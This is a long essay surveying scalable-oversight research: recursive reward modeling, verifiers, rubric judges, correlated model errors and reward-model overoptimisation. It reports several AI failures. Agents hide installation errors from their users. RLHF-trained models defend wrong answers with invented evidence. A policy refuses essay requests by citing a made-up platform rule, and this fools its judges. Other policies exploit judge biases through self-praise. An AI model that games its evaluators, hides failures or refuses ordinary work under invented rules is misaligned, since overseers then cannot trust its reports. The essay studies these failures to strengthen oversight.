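*DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), a report from DeepSeek, describes a system that trains its evaluators. One model writes mathematical proofs and a verifier looks for faults in them. Earlier training had rewarded correct final answers, but a correct answer can follow from an invalid argument, and many theorems have no final answer to compare. The verifier can also invent faults, so DeepSeek added a step called meta-verification, in which a second evaluator checks whether the faults are real. DeepSeek reports that this substantially reduced invented faults.

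As a hypothetical example, suppose a verifier reports a fault in 90 of 100 flawed proofs and in 30 of 100 correct ones, so 75% of its reports concern flawed proofs. A second evaluator then checks these reports, rejecting 80% of the invented faults and 5% of the real ones. Reports on about 86 flawed proofs and 6 correct ones remain, which raises the share concerning flawed proofs to 93%. The ten flawed proofs that the verifier passed are still missed, because the second evaluator only checks reported faults.

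Faults in harder proofs take more searching to find. DeepSeek used additional computation to label proofs that were increasingly hard to verify, with no human annotation, and trained the verifier on these labels. The better verifier then helped to train the proof writer, which produced harder proofs to label. Repeated searching can plausibly help a lot. If each independent attempt has a 50% chance of finding a fault, four attempts have a 94% chance of finding it. But more attempts don't help if the verifier would never recognise the fault, and the faulty proof would then enter the training data labelled as correct.

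This loop is closer to recursive reward modeling than a single critic is, and some of its labels no longer depend on people. But DeepSeek showed that it worked on competition mathematics, where mathematicians can mark a proof against known solutions. If the evaluators had started to agree on bad proofs, the competition results could have revealed it.

### Rubrics tied to verified outcomes

*Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* tests how much a learned evaluator depends on outside checks. Its agents delegate subtasks to copies of themselves, up to three levels deep. In one of its two test games, the agent has to craft an item from parts, looking up recipes and handing the parts to other copies. Before a copy starts work, the agent that delegated the subtask writes a rubric that it can't change afterwards. The same network later scores the work against the rubric, and the score becomes the reward.

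The network also has to learn to write good rubrics. For this, the researchers run the same subtask several times from the same starting point and find out which attempts succeeded. Each pair of a success and a failure then adds a loss:

loss = max(0, δ − score of the success + score of the failure)

Here δ is the margin by which the success should outscore the failure. If δ is 0.2 and a rubric gives the success 0.7 and the failure 0.6, the loss is 0.1. If the scores are reversed, the loss is 0.3. If the success scores at least 0.2 higher than the failure, the loss is zero.

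The researchers compared this with *Recursive Agent Optimization* (2026), an earlier method that rewards each copy based on whether it passes or fails its subtask. In the crafting game, the average success rate rose from 69% to 74%. In the other game, which tests coordination, it rose from 52% to 65%. Part of that gain came from a separate reward for dividing the task well.

Rubrics from a network that was not trained to write them reached only 51% in the coordination game, no better than the earlier method. Training the rubrics against known successes and failures raised this to 60%, before the researchers added the reward for dividing the task. In the crafting game, they also tried rewarding rubrics for spreading their scores widely, which requires no knowledge of which attempts succeeded, but success fell from 75% to 66%. A wide spread does not show that a rubric is good, because the spread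 would be just as wide if every failure scored above every success.

In the coordination game, the learned rubrics cut the total number of calls to an external judge model during training from about 148,000 to 36,000. The judge's verdicts on subtasks were only a model's judgments, which no program could check, so the method worked even with a partly ungrounded step. However, the game determined whether the whole task had succeeded, and this result supplied both the agent's top-level reward and the reported success rates.

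These results all come from one small model (4 billion parameters) in two artificial games. The researchers leave to future work tasks whose final outcome can't be verified exactly. Training with rubrics on such tasks raises other problems.

### How much the checks contributed

| Study | Levels of evaluation | Check used | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Usually four rounds of summaries | People who had read the whole book | Over 5% of summaries scored 6 out of 7, but the average was far below human summaries |
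| Saunders and colleagues | One | Flaws hidden by the writers | People found 45% of hidden flaws with help, 27% without |
| Bowman and colleagues | One | Answer keys | 75% on exam questions with help, 57% without |
| McAleese and colleagues | One | Planted bugs and test suites | Critics caught more bugs than people, but did not help people pick working competition code |
| Wen and colleagues | Up to three | Answer keys | Accuracy rose with each level among people, mostly because of extra effort |
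| *DeepSeekMath-V2* | Two | Competition mathematics | Far fewer invented faults |
| *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* | One, at each split of a task | Outcomes verified by the game, plus a judge model for some subtasks | 65% success in the coordination game, against 52% for the earlier method |

These experiments support only the conclusion that assistance can make people or models better evaluators on tasks where somebody knows the answers. The evidence is fairly strong for one level of assistance and weak for more. Researchers needed the known answers to measure every gain, and in several cases the answers also improved the training. Critics learned better from code with a known bug, and rubrics were better when learned from known successes. Ungrounded tasks have no known answers for measuring gains or training evaluators.

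None of these studies runs the full recursion on a task without an outside check. Wu and colleagues came closest, because their labellers judged the higher-level summaries without reading the books, and those judgements trained the model. The labellers gave the individual steps much better marks than readers gave the finished summaries. The researchers could see this difference only because they had paid people to read the books.

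## How errors pass from one level to the next

In OpenAI's book experiment, a mistake in a low-level summary could reach the summary of the whole novel without any labeller noticing. Leike and colleagues call it an important open question whether recursive reward modeling has the same weakness. Mistakes by the assistant A(k−1) could cause larger mistakes in training A(k), or the training could correct some of them at each level, so that they shrink.

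### The induction argument

The hopeful argument resembles a proof by induction. In the base case, A1 acts as the user intends because the user can judge its work unaided. In the inductive step, if A(k−1) acts as intended, the user can train A(k) to do so too with help from A(k−1). If both held, every agent would act as intended, however many levels the hierarchy had.

The base case requires accurate unaided judgements and a reward model that learns them. The inductive step requires that the assistant's help is enough for the user to judge A(k)'s work, that the new reward model learns the user's verdicts, and that A(k) does not exploit the mistakes that remain. These conditions must hold at every level, including for tasks that nobody has yet tried to judge.

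The inductive argument also needs a limit on how far errors accumulate from one level to the next. An assistant that is nearly always right might help train an agent that is slightly less reliable. If this happened each time, little reliability would be left after several levels.

A simple model, offered only as an illustration, shows what such a limit depends on:

e(k) ≤ s + r · e(k−1)

Here e(k) is the share of the user's verdicts at level k that are wrong. The number s is the share that could be wrong even if the level below had been free of mistakes, and r is the rate at which mistakes carry over from that level. If s and e(1) are both 2%, the upper limit on wrong verdicts develops as follows:

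| Level | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 2 | 3% | 4% | 5% |
| 3 | 3.5% | 6% | 9.5% |
| 5 | 3.9% | 10% | 26% |
| 7 | 4.0% | 14% | 64% |
| 9 | 4.0% | 18% | over 100% |

With r = 0.5, the limit settles near s / (1 − r), or 4%. With r = 1, it rises by two percentage points a level. With r = 1.5, it exceeds the 50% error rate of a coin toss by the seventh level and passes 100% at the ninth, where it no longer rules anything out. Actual errors could be much rarer than the limit, but nobody could rely on that without measuring them.

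The rate r is below 1 when the user catches many of the assistant's mistakes. For example, if the assistant wrongly reports that a heroine's eyes change colour, the user can check both pages. But r can be above 1 when one mistake makes many verdicts wrong. Suppose an assistant has learned to ignore citations. Early in A(k)'s training, few of its research papers contain invented citations, so few verdicts are wrong. But A(k) gets as much reward for an invented citation as for a real one, and an invented one can support any claim, so after long training most papers may contain them.

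Some evidence suggests that mistakes can fade from one level to the next. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) trained larger language models on labels from smaller ones. Across 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks, the smaller models were right about 79% of the time on average and the larger ones 82.5%, so the larger models had not simply copied their teachers' mistakes. However, the study tested only one level, and the larger models learned to predict labels, not to search for outputs that would earn a high score, which is how a policy finds weak points in the model that scores it.

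To estimate r, developers could put extra mistakes into the labels that train the assistant and count how many more verdicts go wrong at the next level. If ten extra percentage points of error at one level lead to five at the next, r is about 0.5. But developers can do this only for tasks where somebody has an outside way to check the verdicts. For an ungrounded task, they would have to use an estimate from a different task. That estimate is likely to be too low, because users also tend to be able to confirm what the assistant reports on tasks with outside checks.

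### Criteria missing from the evaluation

The model above treats errors as wrong verdicts on questions that somebody asked. An agent can also go wrong on an aspect of its work that nobody assesses, so the user has to divide the evaluation into parts that together cover all of the work.

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained a model to summarise news articles and rewarded it on only one criterion, agreement with the article. The summaries quickly became shorter and contained fewer numbers. Leaving out a number avoids the risk of getting it wrong, and the reward did not require the summaries to be informative.

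Leike and colleagues propose using the agents themselves to find such gaps. A2 suggests how to divide up the evaluation, and A1 names aspects the suggestion leaves out. For a fantasy novel, A2 might list plot, characters, grammar and prose, and A1 might object that nobody is checking whether the book copies an existing one. The user would immediately see that this matters, so this method should work well for criteria that people forget but recognise when reminded.

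Recursive reward modeling works less well for criteria that nobody involved would think of. In the 1930s, manufacturers adopted chlorofluorocarbons for refrigerators because they did not burn and were much less toxic than the alternatives. Chemists realised only in 1974 that these gases could destroy the ozone layer. An assistant trained by chemists of the 1930s might have flagged leaks or corrosion, but it would have been unlikely to flag effects on the upper atmosphere. If it had, its trainers might well have marked the objection as far-fetched.

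When A1 has no further objections, the user also can't tell whether the list is complete or A1 has the same gap as A2.

Leike and colleagues mention the alternative of judging a proposed breakdown by its real-world results. That would have exposed the problem with chlorofluorocarbons, though decades late. It also relies on outside evidence, so it is unavailable for the tasks that most need it.

### What the user cannot see

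A complete list of criteria is still not enough if the user can't see how well an output meets them. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) worked out what ordinary RLHF teaches an agent when the user sees only part of what happened. In their model, the user forms a belief about the rest and prefers whatever seems better on average under that belief. The agent therefore learns to do what looks best to the user.

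One of their examples is an agent that installs software for a user who reads only the log. The agent can skip a package called CUDA, try to install it, or try with a command that discards error messages. These values are invented, but suppose a successful installation is worth 6, skipping it is worth 0, and a logged failure is worth −5. A hidden failure is worth −9, because the user doesn't know that anything needs fixing. If half of all attempts succeed, an ordinary attempt is worth 0.5 on average and one that discards error messages is worth −1.5.

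A log that doesn't mention CUDA could mean the agent skipped it or hid a failure. A user who thinks there is a 10% chance of a hidden failure values this log at −0.9. Hiding errors then appears to be worth 2.55 on average (half of 6 plus half of −0.9), so training favours it over the open attempt. Training stops favouring it only if the user puts the chance of a hidden failure above about 56%. Lang and colleagues ran their own version of this example, and the agent changed its behaviour at the level of suspicion their theory predicted.

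They call this failure deceptive inflation. It occurs when the user overestimates the agent's work more than they would overestimate the best possible agent's work, and the agent's work also looks better to them than the best possible agent's would. The definition does not require the agent to intend to deceive anyone.

The other failure is overjustification, in which an agent gives up real value so that the user will not underestimate its work. In a second installation example, the log doesn't show a successful installation unless the agent turns on detailed messages, which the user finds a nuisance. If the user suspects that a missing entry means the agent skipped the job, the agent learns to produce the long log anyway. Lang and colleagues compare this to a PhD student who spends an entire weekly meeting going through last week's work, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

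They prove that at least one of the two failures must occur whenever a policy that looks best to the user is not truly best and a truly best policy does not look best. The proof assumes that what happened fully determines what the user sees, but in recursive reward modeling the user sees the assistant's report, which also depends on how the assistant was trained. A good report reduces the problem by revealing the hidden failure, but if the report misses it, the user still has a log that doesn't show the failure and may be less suspicious.

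More feedback does not remove such a blind spot. Suppose a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent discarded error messages, and the user thinks the agent discarded them in 10% of successful installations. A success is truly worth 6 in both cases. But the user would make exactly the same choices if a success were worth 5 when the agent kept the messages and 15 when it discarded them, because the average would still be 6. An agent trained on those values would hide its errors.

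Lang and colleagues show exactly what remains unknown in such cases. Let G be the true value of each course of events, and let B be the operation that turns these values into what the user expects after seeing the log. Then another set of values fits all the user's choices if it has the form

G + G′ + c, where B·G′ = 0

The constant c doesn't matter because it raises everything equally. G′ can matter a great deal because it contains differences in value that cancel out in the user's expectations. In the example, G′ is −1 for an open success and +9 for a success with discarded messages (0.9 × −1 + 0.1 × 9 = 0). This result assumes unlimited comparisons and full knowledge of the user's beliefs. If two reward functions agree on everything the assisted user can see, they predict the same choices, so more comparisons cannot distinguish them. Another level of assistance helps only if it reveals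 something on which the two functions differ.

### Modelling the user's beliefs

One remedy is to interpret feedback according to what the evaluator thought had happened. In an early OpenAI experiment, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball, but evaluators watching a video sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of it. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, suggest that if developers know the evaluator believed the hand had grasped the ball, they can credit the approval to grasping rather than hovering.

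Lang and Forré treat the value a user places on the agent's behaviour as the sum of the values of its features, such as whether the hand grasped the ball and whether it moved smoothly. If a user values one clip at 5, believing that the hand grasped the ball smoothly, and another at 3, believing that it grasped the ball but jerked, then grasping is worth 3 and smoothness 2. If the user believed that every clip showed both features or neither, the feedback would give only their combined value. Lang and Forré call a model of the user's beliefs complete if no such ambiguity about the value of the agent's behaviour remains.

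Nobody can write down everything a person believes about an agent's behaviour, but Lang and Forré show that a looser model of those beliefs can be enough. The model has to be complete and flexible enough to represent every set of values, and the resulting feedback, that the person's real beliefs allow. They propose building such models from the internal representations of large AI models, but they ran no experiments.

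Lang and colleagues had earlier tried the basic idea on four toy cases in which ordinary training failed. When they gave the training procedure the user's exact beliefs, it found the best policy in three of the four. In one of those three, their theory implied that the feedback was still ambiguous, and they attributed the success to luck. They also proved that if there is no ambiguity, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred values.

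This remedy suits the robot hand because the simulator records where the ball is. Even after the reward model has learned that grasping is good, something still has to detect whether the hand has grasped the ball. For a philosophical essay, the corresponding feature might be whether the argument is sound. Detecting that the user wrongly believed the argument was sound requires determining that it was unsound, which is the judgement the user needed help with.

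### Models that make the same mistakes

An assistant can make up for the user's blind spots only if it doesn't share them. It also has to notice the agent's mistakes, which is harder if it makes the same ones. Leike and colleagues allow for agents that share weights or are copies of one another. Such agents have learned from much the same data, so one is likely to miss a false claim that another repeats.

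Language models share many mistakes even when different companies build them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. On one, with 71 models, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On the other, with 349 models, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random. Agreement was higher for models from the same company or with the same architecture, and for more accurate models.

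Part of this agreement may come from the questions. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and a mistake in the answer key would make two correct models appear to share an error. But neither explains the higher agreement between models from the same company.

More recent models also fail together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models, including leading ones from mid-2026, on mathematics problems. All 67 failed on 17 of the 330 problems that every model attempted, or about 5%. A calculation based on how often each pair failed together predicted only about 2%. Checking assistants two at a time can therefore underestimate how often a larger group will all fail together.

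When two models share a mistake, one will mark the other's wrong answer as correct. Kim and colleagues used some models to mark the answers of others and found that the markers gave too much credit to models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company.

Goel and colleagues found a similar bias among nine judge models scoring 39 others. The average correlation between a model's score and its similarity to the judge was 0.84. Better models are also more similar to good judges, but after the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, a large Qwen model judged 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the small Qwen model scored lower on multiple-choice versions of the questions (41% against 51%). An assistant from the same family as the agent might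 overrate its work in the same way.

Using an assistant from a different family seems an obvious precaution, but it may achieve little. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, measured how often two models accept the same false claim. If they accept a share p₁ and p₂ of false claims, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the share that both accept is

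p₁p₂ + ρ · √(p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂))

In one set of tests, Gorbett and colleagues read each model's verdict from its internal activations. Choosing models from different families reduced ρ from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another way of reading the activations, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

The formula shows why the effect is small. Suppose an agent and its assistant each accept 20% of false claims and ρ is 0.36. They will accept the same false claim 9.8% of the time, compared with 4% if their errors were independent. Reducing ρ to 0.26 lowers this to 8.2%. Halving the assistant's error rate while keeping ρ at 0.36 lowers it to 6.3%. This suggests choosing the most accurate assistant available, even if it is related to the agent.

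However, Goel and colleagues compared 130 models and found that the more capable ones made more similar mistakes. If halving the assistant's error rate also raised ρ to 0.6, both would accept 9.2% of false claims and most of the benefit would be lost. Gorbett and colleagues had models judge a fixed set of claims, but they suspect that errors may be more correlated when one model judges text that another has written, as an assistant does.

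### Damping the errors

Leike and colleagues hoped that training could be self-correcting, for example by using ensembles of agents or by training agents to look for mistakes. An ensemble combines the scores of several models. If each judge's error is the sum of a shared part and an independent part of its own, averaging J judges leaves

variance of the error = shared variance + individual variance / J

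as Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, set out. If the shared variance is 1 and the individual variance is 4, one judge has an error variance of 5, four judges have 2, and a hundred have 1.04. Averaging works very well on individual errors and does nothing about shared ones. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) contains a similar result for training. With n unbiased reward models, the true quality of the trained policy approaches the best possible at a rate of 1/√n, but only if the models don't share mistakes.

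Eisenstein and colleagues tested ensembles of five reward models for choosing the best of several summaries of a Reddit post. A larger reward model scored the chosen summary higher than an ordinary one 85.3% of the time when a single model chose, 87.3% when the ensemble's members started from the same pretrained model, and 90% when they had been pretrained separately. Differences that arise early in training evidently make an ensemble more useful.

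When they trained policies against the ensembles, though, some faults became worse because every member rewarded them. Lists made up about 8% of the answers in the human preference data, but about half of the assistant's answers after training. Summaries doubled in length. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes the same failure with several language models evaluating solutions to school mathematics problems. Late in training, the ensemble's reward kept rising while the share of correct answers fell.

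Afrin and Shihab prove that scores alone cannot reveal an error shared by every judge. If every judge gives confident prose one point too many, the scores are the same as if confident prose really were one point better. The judges also agree equally often in both cases, so their level of disagreement cannot expose the error. Telling the cases apart requires evidence from outside the group or an assumption about how the judges err. A single stronger judge is not enough, because its own errors can look like errors shared by all the others.

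Adversarial training looks for such weaknesses directly. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to find poor responses that a reward model scored highly, then added them to its training data. The new reward model was harder to exploit and made later training more stable. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026), policies trained with adversarially trained reward models drifted less from their starting point, and a judge model preferred their answers. These results are encouraging, but the judge may share some of the weaknesses the training was meant to remove.

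In the version Leike and colleagues describe, the user reviews each failure the search finds before it becomes training data. This should work for the software installer, because a user who learns about the discarded error messages can run the installation again and read them. It is much less certain to work for an agent that writes philosophy. The search might find that a reward model gives its highest scores to essays built around a particular thought experiment. Somebody would have to know that the thought experiment doesn't support the essays' conclusion before adding them to the training data as failures.

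## What training does to a judge that nobody can check

A judge model can grade a fixed set of essays well and still be a bad target for training. Suppose it gives sensible marks to 98% of an agent's essays and wildly overrates the other 2%, perhaps because they end with a confident appeal to common sense. If the agent writes 100 essays and a developer keeps the highest-scoring one, there is an 87% chance that the judge overrated it.

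Reinforcement learning also makes confident endings more common with each round, so the 2% error rate the developer measured on the old essays is weak evidence of the error rate on the new ones.

The damage from a judge's errors therefore depends on whether the policy can learn to cause them. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of faulty checkers and judge models and concludes that this matters more than how often the errors occur. In one arithmetic experiment it describes, the checker accepted wrong answers that contained the word "python", and the share of correct answers fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. In another experiment, researchers reversed the rewards for a random 40% of mathematics questions, and the model still scored 72% on a standard test, against 76% with correct rewards. Random errors can do more harm than this (a different model collapsed when 30% of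 the rewards were wrong), but the policy cannot seek them out.

In an early demonstration, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, 2018) froze reward models that had already produced good Atari players and trained new players against them from scratch. In some games the predicted reward kept climbing while the real score collapsed, which the researchers could see because Atari games keep score. The same reward models had worked well earlier, when fresh comparisons kept correcting them during training.

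### The over-optimisation curve

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured the rise and fall more systematically in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a "gold-standard" reward model in place of people to label outputs, then trained proxy reward models on those labels. They optimised policies against the proxies and scored the results with the gold model.

One of their methods was best-of-n sampling, which generates n outputs and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. For this method, the gain in gold score followed the formula

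R(d) = d(a − b·d), where d = √KL(optimised policy ‖ starting policy)

The number a sets how fast quality improves at first, and b sets how fast the proxy's mistakes reduce that improvement. With a = 1 and b = 0.1, the gain is 0.9 at d = 1 and peaks at 2.5 at d = 5. It falls to 1.6 at d = 8 and zero at d = 10, and beyond that the policy is worse than it was before optimisation. In general, the gain peaks at d = a/(2b) and falls to zero at twice that distance.

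These values of a and b simplify the arithmetic but are unrealistic for best-of-n. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) shows that the method's KL divergence is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, so reaching d = 5 would take about 200 billion outputs per prompt. With b = 0.25, the peak would come at d = 2, or about 150 outputs, which a developer could easily generate.

For reinforcement learning the formula is R(d) = d(a − b·log d), which also rises and then falls. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that this formula also fits methods that train a policy directly on comparisons, with no separate reward model. Removing the reward model therefore doesn't prevent overoptimization.

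A developer could use the formula to decide when to stop optimizing, but only after fitting a and b to the true reward. The proxy's score doesn't show where the true reward peaks, because it keeps rising smoothly past that point. An ungrounded task has no true reward to fit, and values of a and b from another task may not carry over.

In the 2022 experiments, the KL penalty raised the proxy score that a policy could reach at a given divergence but did not measurably improve the gold score.

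More data improves quality, but slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) finds that quality grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons behind the reward model and K is the divergence the developer allows. Leaving constants aside, raising K above log M gains nothing. Going from 10,000 comparisons to 100 million doubles log M, which raises the achievable quality by only about 41%. This estimate assumes that the comparisons come from the judge whose opinion counts.

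### When the judge is a person

In these experiments, one model overrated work that another would have marked down. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Jiaxin Wen, Ruiqi Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether standard RLHF has the same effect on people. The researchers used it to train language models on two tasks, answering questions about long stories and writing programs. People then had three to ten minutes to decide whether an answer was correct, and the researchers compared their verdicts with the known answers.

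After training, people approved more of the models' answers, but the answers were no more often correct. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by about 24 percentage points on the stories and 18 on the programs. Nobody had set out to train the models to mislead, but on the stories they learned to defend wrong answers with selective or invented evidence. On the programming task, they wrote code that was harder to read and passed the few tests people tried but failed on other inputs.

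Without the answer key, this training would have looked like a success, since approval went up. The human judges had little time and no assistant, so the result doesn't test recursive reward modeling. An assistant might have found the passage that the model misquoted, or the input that broke the program. But training with an assistant would reward any wrong answers the judges still approved, and the developers would again see approval go up.

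### Rubrics under pressure

A rubric ought to be harder to exploit than an overall score, because the judge answers a series of narrow questions. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* tested this by training a small Qwen model on medical and science questions. The reward came from either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (gpt-oss-120b). On the untrained model's medical answers, the weak judge agreed with a panel of three leading models on 83% of the criteria and the strong judge on 92%.

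Every 25 training steps, the researchers measured what share of the judge's newly credited criteria the whole panel rejected. Under the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. So a judge that was initially right about five times in six ended up wrong about most of what the policy was newly learning to do. Under the strong judge, the share did not rise, staying between 15% and 28%.

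The judges made much the same kinds of mistakes. In about a third of them, the judge gave credit to a response that met only part of a criterion, such as one that named a drug's dose but not its side effects. In others, it credited a claim that the response only implied, or accepted a related statement in place of the right one. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions, which suggests that a stronger judge makes the same kinds of errors less often.

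Correct use of the rubric did not ensure better answers. After medical training with the strong judge, the panel preferred the trained model's answer on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answer on 78.4% when it judged without the rubric. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, and under 9% penalised errors or unwanted material. Listing the facts a good answer should mention is much easier than listing all the ways an answer can mislead.

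A rubric can also require a false answer. In *ImpossibleRubrics*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) had language models write rubrics for questions that the supplied evidence could not settle. One question asked for the exact probability that the drug ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes. The documents reported no prevention trials, and on that basis one model wrote a rubric that gave full marks for answering "0.0%". An answer written to exploit the rubric scored 100 out of 100, while an honest answer explaining that the evidence gave no such number scored 36.

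Across 150 such questions, rubrics from eleven models gave a dishonest answer at least as many points as the honest one 8% to 26% of the time. On the 45 hardest questions, rubrics written from a prepared statement of what an honest answer could and could not claim never did this. This is good evidence that rubrics can work if their writers already know the limits of the evidence on the question.

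In ordinary training nobody knows a judge's biases in advance, so it is hard to tell when a policy starts exploiting them. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoided this problem by planting known biases. They added a bonus to the judge's score when a response contained features such as certain words or praise for itself. The policy exploited the bias in six of eight settings, starting between step 68 and step 478. A model that earned the bonus for self-praise scored 36.1 on a medical benchmark, compared with 47.4 for one trained without the bonus and 42.8 for the untrained model.

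Policies learned to exploit a judge's bias sooner when the favoured feature already tended to appear in good answers. Wang and colleagues suggest that training first reinforces the feature because it accompanies good answers, and later because the judge favours the feature itself. Such a bias is hard to notice when vetting a judge before training, because it does little harm on ordinary outputs.

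### The second judge

Most of these studies detect the problem with a second judge, usually a stronger model from a different developer. It scores the policy's outputs at intervals but never supplies the reward, so training does not directly optimize for its scores. If the two judges' scores rise together and then diverge, the researchers conclude that the policy has begun to exploit the first judge.

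*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) did this every 20 steps, using a second judge that cost about 20 times as much per word as the training judge. In the medical run, both judges' scores rose until about step 240. The second judge's score then fell from its peak of 31.2%, while the training judge's kept rising to 72%. In the science run, the second judge's score fell by more than 21 points.

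The second judge could also be wrong. Yang and colleagues argue that a fixed bias would not produce this pattern. If a judge is five points too harsh at every step, its curve is lower but bends in the same places. They accept that this does not rule out errors that change as the policy changes.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, found a case where this completely hid the failure. They treated gpt-oss-120b as the gold standard and trained smaller judges to agree with it, some of which scored straight away while others reasoned first. A 14-billion-parameter judge that didn't reason agreed with the gold standard slightly more closely than a 4-billion-parameter judge that did (87.8 against 85.9, where 100 is perfect agreement). A developer relying on a static test would have picked the larger judge.

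Policies trained against judges without reasoning, whatever the judge's size, earned nearly top scores from their own judge, but their scores from the gold standard then fell. Policies trained against reasoning judges scored very high with both, so by the usual test they had improved.

The researchers then read more than 100 outputs from the best of these policies and found that it consistently used the same strategy. When asked for an essay on which habits to change to succeed, for example, it refused, cited a made-up platform rule against writing essays, and added a note that the refusal was correct. The strategy also worked on GPT-4.1, the judge in a popular public benchmark, where the policy beat Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash at creative writing about 90% of the time. Rewriting the gold judge's instructions to warn against this strategy didn't stop it.

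The reasoning judges had learned by copying the gold judge's reasoning. When Liu and colleagues left that step out, the policies got undeserved high scores only from their own judge, and the gold judge scored them lower. Presumably the judges that copied the gold judge's reasoning also picked up its weaknesses. A second judge from another company would be more independent, but the experiment doesn't show how much more, because GPT-4.1 came from the same company as the gold judge.

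The outside check here was a person, who could easily see that a refusal is not an essay. A person would be less able to check a subtle philosophical argument that had evolved to please the same two judges.

The choice of second judge also affects how severe the problem appears. Qin and colleagues took 45 rubrics from one model, kept the dishonest answers and their scores fixed, and changed only the set-up of the model that decided whether an answer was dishonest. The measured rate of exploitation was 33.3% with one set-up, 75.6% with another and 66.7% with a third.

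Researchers can calibrate a second judge against people. In the medical and science study, each member of the panel agreed with expert graders about as well as those graders agree with one another, which is a good reason to trust the panel on those subjects. On an ungrounded task, the experts' own verdicts are in question, so agreement with them would be weaker evidence that the judge is reliable.

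### Judging with and without written checks

*CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) provides some recent evidence on how much of a judge's accuracy comes from the model and how much from the standard it is given. The benchmark puts an AI agent in a simulated organisation for a working day, with other models playing its colleagues. The tasks come with 566 written checks on what the agent must or must not do. In one task, the agent runs a television schedule and may not offer an advertiser a replacement slot until the sales manager has agreed.

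A judge model grades each run against the checks. A second model, OpenAI's Astra 6.2, graded 60 of the runs three times each using the same checks, and its verdict matched the first judge's in 178 of the 180 gradings.

Barres and colleagues also asked five models, without showing them the checks, whether the agent had handled the day well. Astra 6.2 answered no for 69% of the runs that the benchmark's judge had failed, but also for 30% of the runs that had passed. The other four models answered no for only 22% to 38% of the failed runs.

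The comparison is imperfect because the runs with checks were different from those without, and a model gave the reference verdicts. On 150 earlier runs where two human reviewers fully agreed, the model's verdict matched theirs 94.7% of the time, and it was more lenient than they were in all eight exceptions. The gap between 178 out of 180 and 69% is probably too large for the difference in runs to explain fully.

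The models' explanations are more informative than the totals. Barres and colleagues examined the failures the models had let pass, using only checks that human reviewers had rated as fair. In 47% of cases the explanation did not mention the failure, in 39% it described what the agent had done and called it right, and in 14% it named a problem but excused it. On two days the agent offered the advertiser an unauthorised slot. The models approved those days every time they read them, and 19 of the 30 explanations described the offer and defended it.

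An assistant that points out flaws could help with the 47% of cases where the judge overlooked something. It would help much less with the 39% where the judge saw the act but applied the wrong standard. The right standard came from the written checks, and people decided what the tasks should test and reviewed those checks. People can do this for office work, where a contract or a manager determines who may promise what. It is unclear who could write such a check for a question that experts can't settle. The benchmark also measures only judging. No policy was trained against these checks, and the rubric experiments give reason to expect that one would find gaps in them.

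### Countermeasures

Developers have several ways to slow this process down, but little evidence on how well they work. Gupta and Joshi found only seven studies that tested a defence against exploitable errors during actual training, each on one task or a few models.

With online feedback, developers can keep collecting judgements on the policy's latest outputs and updating the reward model, as researchers did in the Atari work before freezing the reward model. This corrects a reward model that no longer predicts its evaluators' judgements, and it needs no outside check. It can't correct evaluators who find a wrong answer convincing, because they would give it the same label again.

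Correcting the evaluators requires trusted verdicts, possibly many of them. In the arithmetic experiments that Gupta and Joshi review, the researchers used a correct checker on some steps and the faulty one on the rest. Using the correct checker every ten steps turned stalled learning into slow learning. To prevent a collapse, they had to use it every second step, and even then the policy kept producing the trigger.

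**Stronger judges.** In the rubric study, using the strong judge cut the loss of overall quality by roughly half in medicine and about four fifths in science, as measured by the panel's ratings, which were made without the rubric. A developer can switch to a stronger judge without an outside check, but needs such a check to confirm that the judge is stronger on the task at hand. General ability is some evidence of that, and agreement with another judge is weaker evidence, as the invented platform rule showed.

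A developer can also repair a judge after discovering what fools it. In one experiment reviewed by Gupta and Joshi, extra training on known triggers prevented all eight collapses that had occurred without it. Another search then found new triggers that fooled the repaired judges between 9% and 31% of the time.

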